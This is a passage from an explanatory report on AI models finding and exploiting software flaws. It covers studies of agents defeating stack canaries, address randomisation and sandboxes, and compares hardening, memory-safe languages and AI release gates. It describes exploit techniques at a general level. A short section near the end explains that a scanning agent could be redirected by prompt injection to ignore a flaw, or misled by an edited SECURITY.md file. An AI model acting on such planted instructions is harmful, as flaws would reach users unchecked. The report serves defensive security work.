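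Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but none in the hardest group, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's content sandbox switched off. The two evaluations used different targets and methods, so they don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that a sandbox still makes attacks considerably harder, but that the best models can now succeed despite one.

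Layered defences have also held in some cases. Mythos Preview found several Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. It did better when it could already run programs on the machine, and Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two to four flaws to take full control.

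A sandbox doesn't protect the data that a program inside it is allowed to use. Carlini and colleagues worked with Mythos Preview to turn a browser flaw into an attack that let one website read a visitor's data from another, such as a bank's. An attack like that can do serious harm without reaching the rest of the computer.

### What hardening does

Hardening means using build options and system features that make a flaw harder to exploit but don't remove it. Most of the common ones protect the addresses that determine which code a program runs next.

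| Protection | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Puts a secret value next to a function's return address and stops the program if the value changes | Overwriting data elsewhere |
| Address randomisation | Loads code and data at unpredictable addresses | Attacks that first learn an address |
| Non-executable memory | Stops the processor from running data as code | Reusing the program's own code |
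| Read-only relocation tables | Lock the list of library function addresses after the program starts | Other addresses that the program can still change |
| Control-flow protection | Checks that a jump or call goes to a permitted place | Misusing permitted functions |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a protected second copy of return addresses and stops the program if the two differ | Attacks that don't change a return address |

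Wijayadi and colleagues tested how much hardening helps against an AI agent. They rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited with GPT-5.6, using the first four protections in the table and Fortify, which inserts length checks into common copying functions. They then had Codex try to exploit the rebuilt programs.

| | Original programs | Hardened programs |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the intended flaw | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
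| Completed an exploit | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Average cost | $41.69 | $34.50 |
| Average time | 3.05 hours | 2.49 hours |

Both successful attacks changed data that the canaries and read-only tables don't protect. In one, a JPEG decoder's diagnostic messages revealed memory addresses, which helped Codex get round the randomisation. In the other, Codex kept reconnecting to an HTTP/2 server until its guess about the memory layout was right.

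Wijayadi and colleagues caution that hardening alone doesn't explain the fall from 20 exploits to two. Codex's search varies from run to run, and some attempts failed because of problems delivering the exploit to the target service. The comparison was also biased, because the researchers selected the original programs that Codex had succeeded in exploiting and did not run them again.

The study's repeated runs on 20 unhardened tasks give a rough idea of how much this matters. The published averages imply that Codex exploited five of those tasks at least once in three runs, but only two of the five more than once. So if Codex exploits a task in one run, it has about a two-in-seven chance of exploiting it again in another. A second run on the 20 original programs might therefore have produced about six exploits. Hardening probably helped, but its real effect may be closer to a fall from six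 exploits to two than from 20 to two.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ExploitGym*, giving agents two hours for each of 898 real flaws. They then switched on standard protections and reran the tasks each agent had solved. For ordinary programs, the protections were canaries and address randomisation. The V8 tests added randomisation and V8's internal sandbox. The Linux tests added randomisation and restricted user namespaces, which let ordinary programs reach more of the kernel.

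| Exploits before and after protections | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |

Some of these losses must also be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues reran only the successes. But four less capable models completed 38 exploits between them without the protections and none with them. If chance alone were responsible, at least a few would probably have succeeded again. Hardening therefore seems to stop weaker models almost completely, while the strongest still succeed in a substantial minority of cases.

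Most of these protections are just compiler or system settings, so vendors have little reason to omit them, but they do need to choose the right settings. FreeBSD compiled its kernel with an option that adds canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters. The vulnerable function stored its data in an array of integers, so it had no canary. A stronger version of the same option would have covered it. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the kernel's address. The release pipeline should check the finished files for the intended protections, because a change in build settings can silently remove them.

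### Does AI wear these protections down?

Carlini and colleagues argue that AI will weaken protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They expect protections that impose a hard barrier, such as address randomisation and non-executable memory, to hold up better. Whether a protection is tedious or nearly impossible to bypass can also depend on how a vendor uses it.

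On 64-bit Linux, a stack canary usually has seven unknown bytes, each with 256 possible values. If a server keeps the same canary after a crash, an attacker can sometimes guess it one byte at a time, which takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts. If every connection gets a new canary, the attacker has to guess all seven bytes at once, and each attempt has about a one in 72 quadrillion chance of success. One of the hardened programs that Codex failed to exploit used a new canary for each connection, so Codex couldn't build on earlier guesses.

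Address randomisation depends on keeping the addresses secret. Several of Mythos Preview's Linux attacks used one flaw to find the kernel in memory and another to change the data there. Vendors can make the addresses harder to discover by keeping them out of error messages, choosing a new layout after every crash, and limiting how often a crashing service restarts. However, if restarts are limited, an attacker could keep the service offline by crashing it repeatedly.

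Even a strong new defence may not last. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement uses hardware to label sections of memory and block any access that carries the wrong label. The security firm Calif bypassed it on a Mac with Mythos Preview's help. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) quotes Calif's timeline, in which the team found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. Apple has since fixed the flaws, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. The bypass shows that a small team of human experts with AI can sometimes defeat a major defence in a week, though it doesn't show how many other attacks that defence stops.

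### Memory-safe languages

Hardening makes memory errors harder to exploit, but a memory-safe language prevents most of them. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program write past the end of a block of memory or keep using a block after releasing it. Languages such as Rust, Java and Python normally prevent both errors with checks by the compiler or while the program runs. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to such languages because this reduces the number of flaws, whereas faster patching only shortens the time an attacker can use each one.

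Android offers the best field evidence. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 (Google, 2024) to less than 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). Google reports that the number of these flaws fell too, to an estimated 36 in 2024, so the drop in share wasn't simply due to an increase in other flaws. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages at the time, and Google had mainly changed the language of new code, so a vendor can benefit without rewriting everything.

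Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if it had another 99 undiscovered flaws, its rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate in the C and C++ code.

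The one known flaw was in an unsafe section, where Rust lets programmers handle memory directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe. Android's hardened memory allocator, which places inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory, would have made the program crash before an attacker could exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview found a similar error in the unsafe part of a memory-safe virtual machine monitor, which keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit.

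Switching to a memory-safe language such as Rust may also save work later. Google's developers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++. These comparisons aren't conclusive, since developers may choose Rust for different kinds of work. Learning Rust also takes time, and existing C and C++ libraries will remain in use. Code that reads files or messages from strangers is probably the most useful place to start. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with memory-safe versions.

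Memory-safe languages don't prevent flaws in which a program correctly follows a wrong rule. The cohttp flaw that exposed private files was in OCaml code, and OCaml is memory-safe. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a phone flaw that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Mythos Preview has found web applications that let anyone become an administrator. Injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as a command, are also possible in any language. Attackers are known to have used AI systems mostly against web applications, where flaws like these are common. Memory-safe languages would therefore probably do more for browsers, operating systems and media software than for the targets of those attacks.

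## Can AI testing remove the flaws before release?

AI testing can stop some flaws before release, but most of the flaws companies have found with it were in software already in use. In May 2026, for example, Google kept more than 20 security flaws from reaching Chrome users, while it fixed 1,072 security flaws through the two major versions of Chrome released before the end of July.

### The developer's head start

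Attackers have to start from what a vendor publishes, while the vendor's developers have the source code, the build tools and a record of past flaws. The developers can also examine each change before anyone else sees it. If they catch a mistake at that stage, no user runs the flawed code and attackers have no patch to study.

AI models are good at finding software flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws for Firefox 150 with Claude Mythos Preview.

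The developers had no head start on flaws in code that had already shipped, because attackers could have searched the same code with a similar model. Checking each new change before release is the only way for developers to search the code before attackers can.

### How a release gate works

A release gate is a set of checks that a change must pass before it can ship. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one for Chrome in detail, and Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes similar steps for Windows. Together they work roughly like this:

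1. Scan the change. Google's models check code as developers submit it, and further tools examine all changes every 24 hours. The models need to see the surrounding code too. A function that copies a message without checking its length is safe as long as every caller checks first, so a new caller that skips the check creates a flaw even though the copying code hasn't changed.
2. Reproduce the flaw. The system discards duplicates and runs any proof of concept on the affected version. At Microsoft, models from several families debate each candidate before a separate system tries to prove it.
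3. Propose a fix. One agent writes several versions, and a second agent criticises them and picks the best.
4. Test the fix. Other agents write new tests, and Microsoft also uses AI to choose the existing tests that the change is most likely to break.
5. Accept or reject it. At both companies a person reviews the code.

Google scans the same code repeatedly because a model can miss a flaw in one scan and find it in the next. It still uses fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, because fuzzing is better at finding flaws that involve distant parts of the code.

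The second step matters most for keeping false alarms down. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes a day and five contain a security flaw. A scanner that catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless changes will raise about 24 alarms, of which four are real. Requiring a working proof of concept removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also removes real flaws that the agent can't trigger, such as most of the race conditions in the Linux tests. A sensible gate would block a release automatically if a flaw has been reproduced and send other serious warnings to a person.

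Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the company's MDASH scanner, which uses more than 100 specialised agents, found all 21 planted flaws in one test with no false alarms. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so this result is weak evidence of how many real flaws get through. Google says its gate blocked more than 20 flaws but doesn't say how many it missed.

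### What the companies counted

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. OpenAI has an equivalent programme called Daybreak. In the programme's open-source branch, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers check the AI's findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives the totals.

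| Programme | Total | What the number counts | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, to 22 May 2026 | Over 10,000 | Flaws of high or critical severity | All |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 37,966 | Possible flaws, most of them unreviewed | All |
| Daybreak's open-source work, 65 projects | 1,885 | Findings that still need checking | All, with expert help |
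| Chrome 149 and 150 | 1,072 | Security fixes | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 2026 to 10 November | Over 5,100 | Security fixes | Not stated for the year |

These totals can't be ranked, because some count possible flaws and others count finished fixes. Chrome's is the most striking, because the two versions contained more security fixes than the previous 23 combined. Google says that models now draft fixes for most flaws, but it doesn't say how many of the 1,072 flaws were found by models. Outsiders also contributed, and by March Google had received more bug reports than in all of 2025.

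Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. In October 2026 it fixed 1,413, more than in the whole of 2020, its previous record year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company credits language models for the high volume. As recently as April, a spokesperson had said that the month's large release did "not reflect a significant increase in AI‑driven discoveries", according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge* (2026).

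The share of Microsoft's monthly fixes attributed to AI is available only for May. Techzine's *Microsoft patches 137 vulnerabilities and deploys AI scanner* (2026) attributes 16 of that month's 137 fixes, or about 12%, to MDASH. AI's true share was probably higher, because Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) also credits other AI work inside the company and outside researchers who used AI.

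Even the monthly totals differ between sources. Rapid7 (2026) gives 200 flaws for June, leaving out 360 in browsers, while WeLiveSecurity (2026), a site run by the security company ESET, gives 571. Microsoft's Edge uses the same underlying code as Chrome, so the larger total includes some flaws that Google also counts.

It is also unclear how many attacks these fixes prevented. By October 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, but only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in that time. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI "is creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". He may be right, but the count could be low whether the fixes were useless or very effective, because a flaw that a vendor fixes before attackers find it never reaches the list.

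Microsoft's November release included 1,094 fixes, only one of them for a flaw under attack. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws. Childs thinks attackers are turning to published patches because AI is better at working from them than at finding new flaws in closed-source software. If he is right, catching a flaw before release also avoids a public patch that attackers could use.

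### False reports and maintainers' time

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. The 94.2% also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, 3,225 did not go through this outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

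Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn findings, while Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patches. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, received five reports, of which one was a security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Five reports are too few to give a rate, but the gap in severity ratings is large enough to matter because maintainers use these ratings to decide what to fix first.

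Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The maintainers' workload partly explains why so few were patched. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November the reports covered 680 projects, with about seven flaws per project. At two weeks per flaw, a volunteer patching seven in turn would need more than three months.

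Companies can fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. A release gate also makes fixes faster, because the developer who wrote the flawed change is usually still working on it and nobody has to coordinate a disclosure.

### How good are AI-written fixes?

Measured success rates are scarce. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems working without human help found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%. OpenAI reports that Daybreak has produced 661 patches for open-source projects and that maintainers have accepted 458, or 69%. Maintainers may still be considering some of the others. Experts also worked on these patches, so 69% isn't the success rate of a model working alone.

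A maintainer can also accept an incomplete fix. For example, an image decoder might multiply width by height by four to decide how many bytes of memory to set aside, and store the result as a 32-bit number. An image 65,536 pixels wide and 16,384 high needs 2³² bytes, which wraps round to zero. An AI proposes rejecting any image at least 65,536 pixels wide. The original attack now fails and normal photographs still open, so the fix passes both tests. But an attacker can swap the width and height and still get zero. The proper fix is to check whether the product is too large for a 32-bit number.

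People also make this kind of mistake, as they did in the first repairs to the Linux flaw Copy Fail. A gate can catch some incomplete fixes by giving the repaired program to a fresh agent and asking it to trigger the flaw another way. The gate should also test inputs that people legitimately use, because a fix that rejects too much will break something.

If a Windows change causes problems after release, Microsoft can often reverse that one change without removing the rest of the update, which limits the damage from a bad fix.

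### The scanner as a target

A scanning agent may read code from strangers, so it is open to prompt injection and needs the same limits as any other agent in the build system. Google keeps its internal scanners on locked-down machines without general internet access, and the scanners only read source code. This limits what an attacker could gain, but a hidden instruction might still make a scanner ignore a flaw.

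Chrome's developers also write SECURITY.md files for the models, describing which inputs the program should trust. These files reduce false alarms, but an attacker who could edit one might declare a dangerous input safe. The scanner should therefore read the approved copy from the main branch instead of the copy in the change it is checking.

The list of findings needs protection too, because anyone who stole it would have a collection of unpatched flaws. Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding until it can safely release the details. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the record.

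*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and concludes that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority is firmly limited or whose behaviour others can audit.

### Does faster coding cancel the gain?

AI also writes much of the code that these scanners check, and older tests found flaws in a large share of it. In 2021, researchers at New York University gave GitHub Copilot 89 tasks in which security mistakes are common, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote had a flaw. In 2025, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found a flaw in 45% of the results.

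These rates are weak evidence about code written with AI today. The models are old, the tasks were chosen to make mistakes likely, and nobody reviewed the code as a development team would. A useful comparison would give people and current models the same work, put all the code through normal review and count the flaws that reach users.

If AI doubles the amount of new code and the flaw rate stays the same, pre-release testing must catch half of the new flaws to keep the number of released flaws from rising. If the flaw rate also doubles, it must catch three quarters.

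The table also includes the old flaws. In this example, a product starts with 10,000 undiscovered flaws, developers find and fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, and they would normally release 100 new ones a month. All these numbers are invented.

| | New flaws released each month | Flaws left after a year | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | About 1,150 | 500 |
| No gate, twice as much code | 200 | About 1,620 | 1,000 |
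| Gate that catches 80% | 20 | About 780 | 100 |
| Same gate, twice as much code | 40 | About 870 | 200 |

In the long run, the number of remaining flaws equals the number of new flaws released each month divided by the share of flaws fixed each month. In the first year, clearing old flaws matters more than the pre-release testing gate. Later, the gate has the larger effect, and it stops more flaws than the extra code adds. But fixing 20% of flaws a month is optimistic for volunteer projects, whose maintainers had patched only about 12% of Anthropic's reports by November.

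AI coding can also reduce flaws. Google expects it to speed up projects that would have taken years, such as replacing Chrome's riskiest components with Rust versions.

### Will the flaws run out?

The WeLiveSecurity article expresses hope that AI testing will remove nearly all flaws before release. People could never have searched 30 years of software, but AI might eventually search all of it. If developers also scan new code before release, discoveries of flaws would peak and then fall to a low level. The article acknowledges that this may be "misplaced optimism".

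The same article describes a keynote at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026 that gives some reason for doubt. Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University and his undergraduate students found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. They had read that Mythos Preview had found 479, and thought its workflow explained the difference. Their total rose to about 600 when they added similar workflows to their own models, and to about 1,000 when they trained the models on the properties of known flaws. They were then finding flaws faster than they could report them and propose fixes.

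The team more than tripled the number of flaws it found by improving its method. So a scanner that stops finding flaws may only have reached the limit of what it can detect. The number of flaws could still be finite, but a month with few or no new findings wouldn't show that few were left.

Comparing two independent searches would give a better estimate. If one finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose the students' 1,000 flaws and Mythos Preview's 479 came from the same version of Linux. If 400 were on both lists, the total would be about 1,200, and the two searches would have found most of them. If only 50 were on both, the total would be about 9,600. This method tends to underestimate the total because two models are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

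Finding every flaw wouldn't protect people who run old versions. Microsoft has extended free security updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, and Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, notes that Apple's November fixes covered iOS 18 as well as newer versions. But such support eventually ends, and flaws found afterwards in code shared with a newer version may remain in the old one permanently.

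Access to the best models is also uneven. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June, and OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. But Chrome alone ships about 1,700 components from outside projects, far more than the 680 projects that had received reports from Anthropic. Open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the best models, so attackers may have an equally good model before a project that waits a year for access.

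Three kinds of data would help to settle the dispute:

- How many flaws the same model finds when it searches the same version again on the same budget, and how many more a newer model finds there.
- How many flaws people later discover in changes that had passed a release gate.
- How old each newly found flaw is. If the old stock is running out, a growing share of discoveries should be in recent code.

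Monthly totals of fixes can't replace these figures, because they also depend on how many people are available to write and test the fixes. Microsoft's total fell from 1,413 in October to 1,094 in November, which could mean that there were fewer flaws to fix or that Microsoft finished fewer of the fixes it needed. Google could answer the question about age, since its system already records when each Chrome flaw first entered the code.
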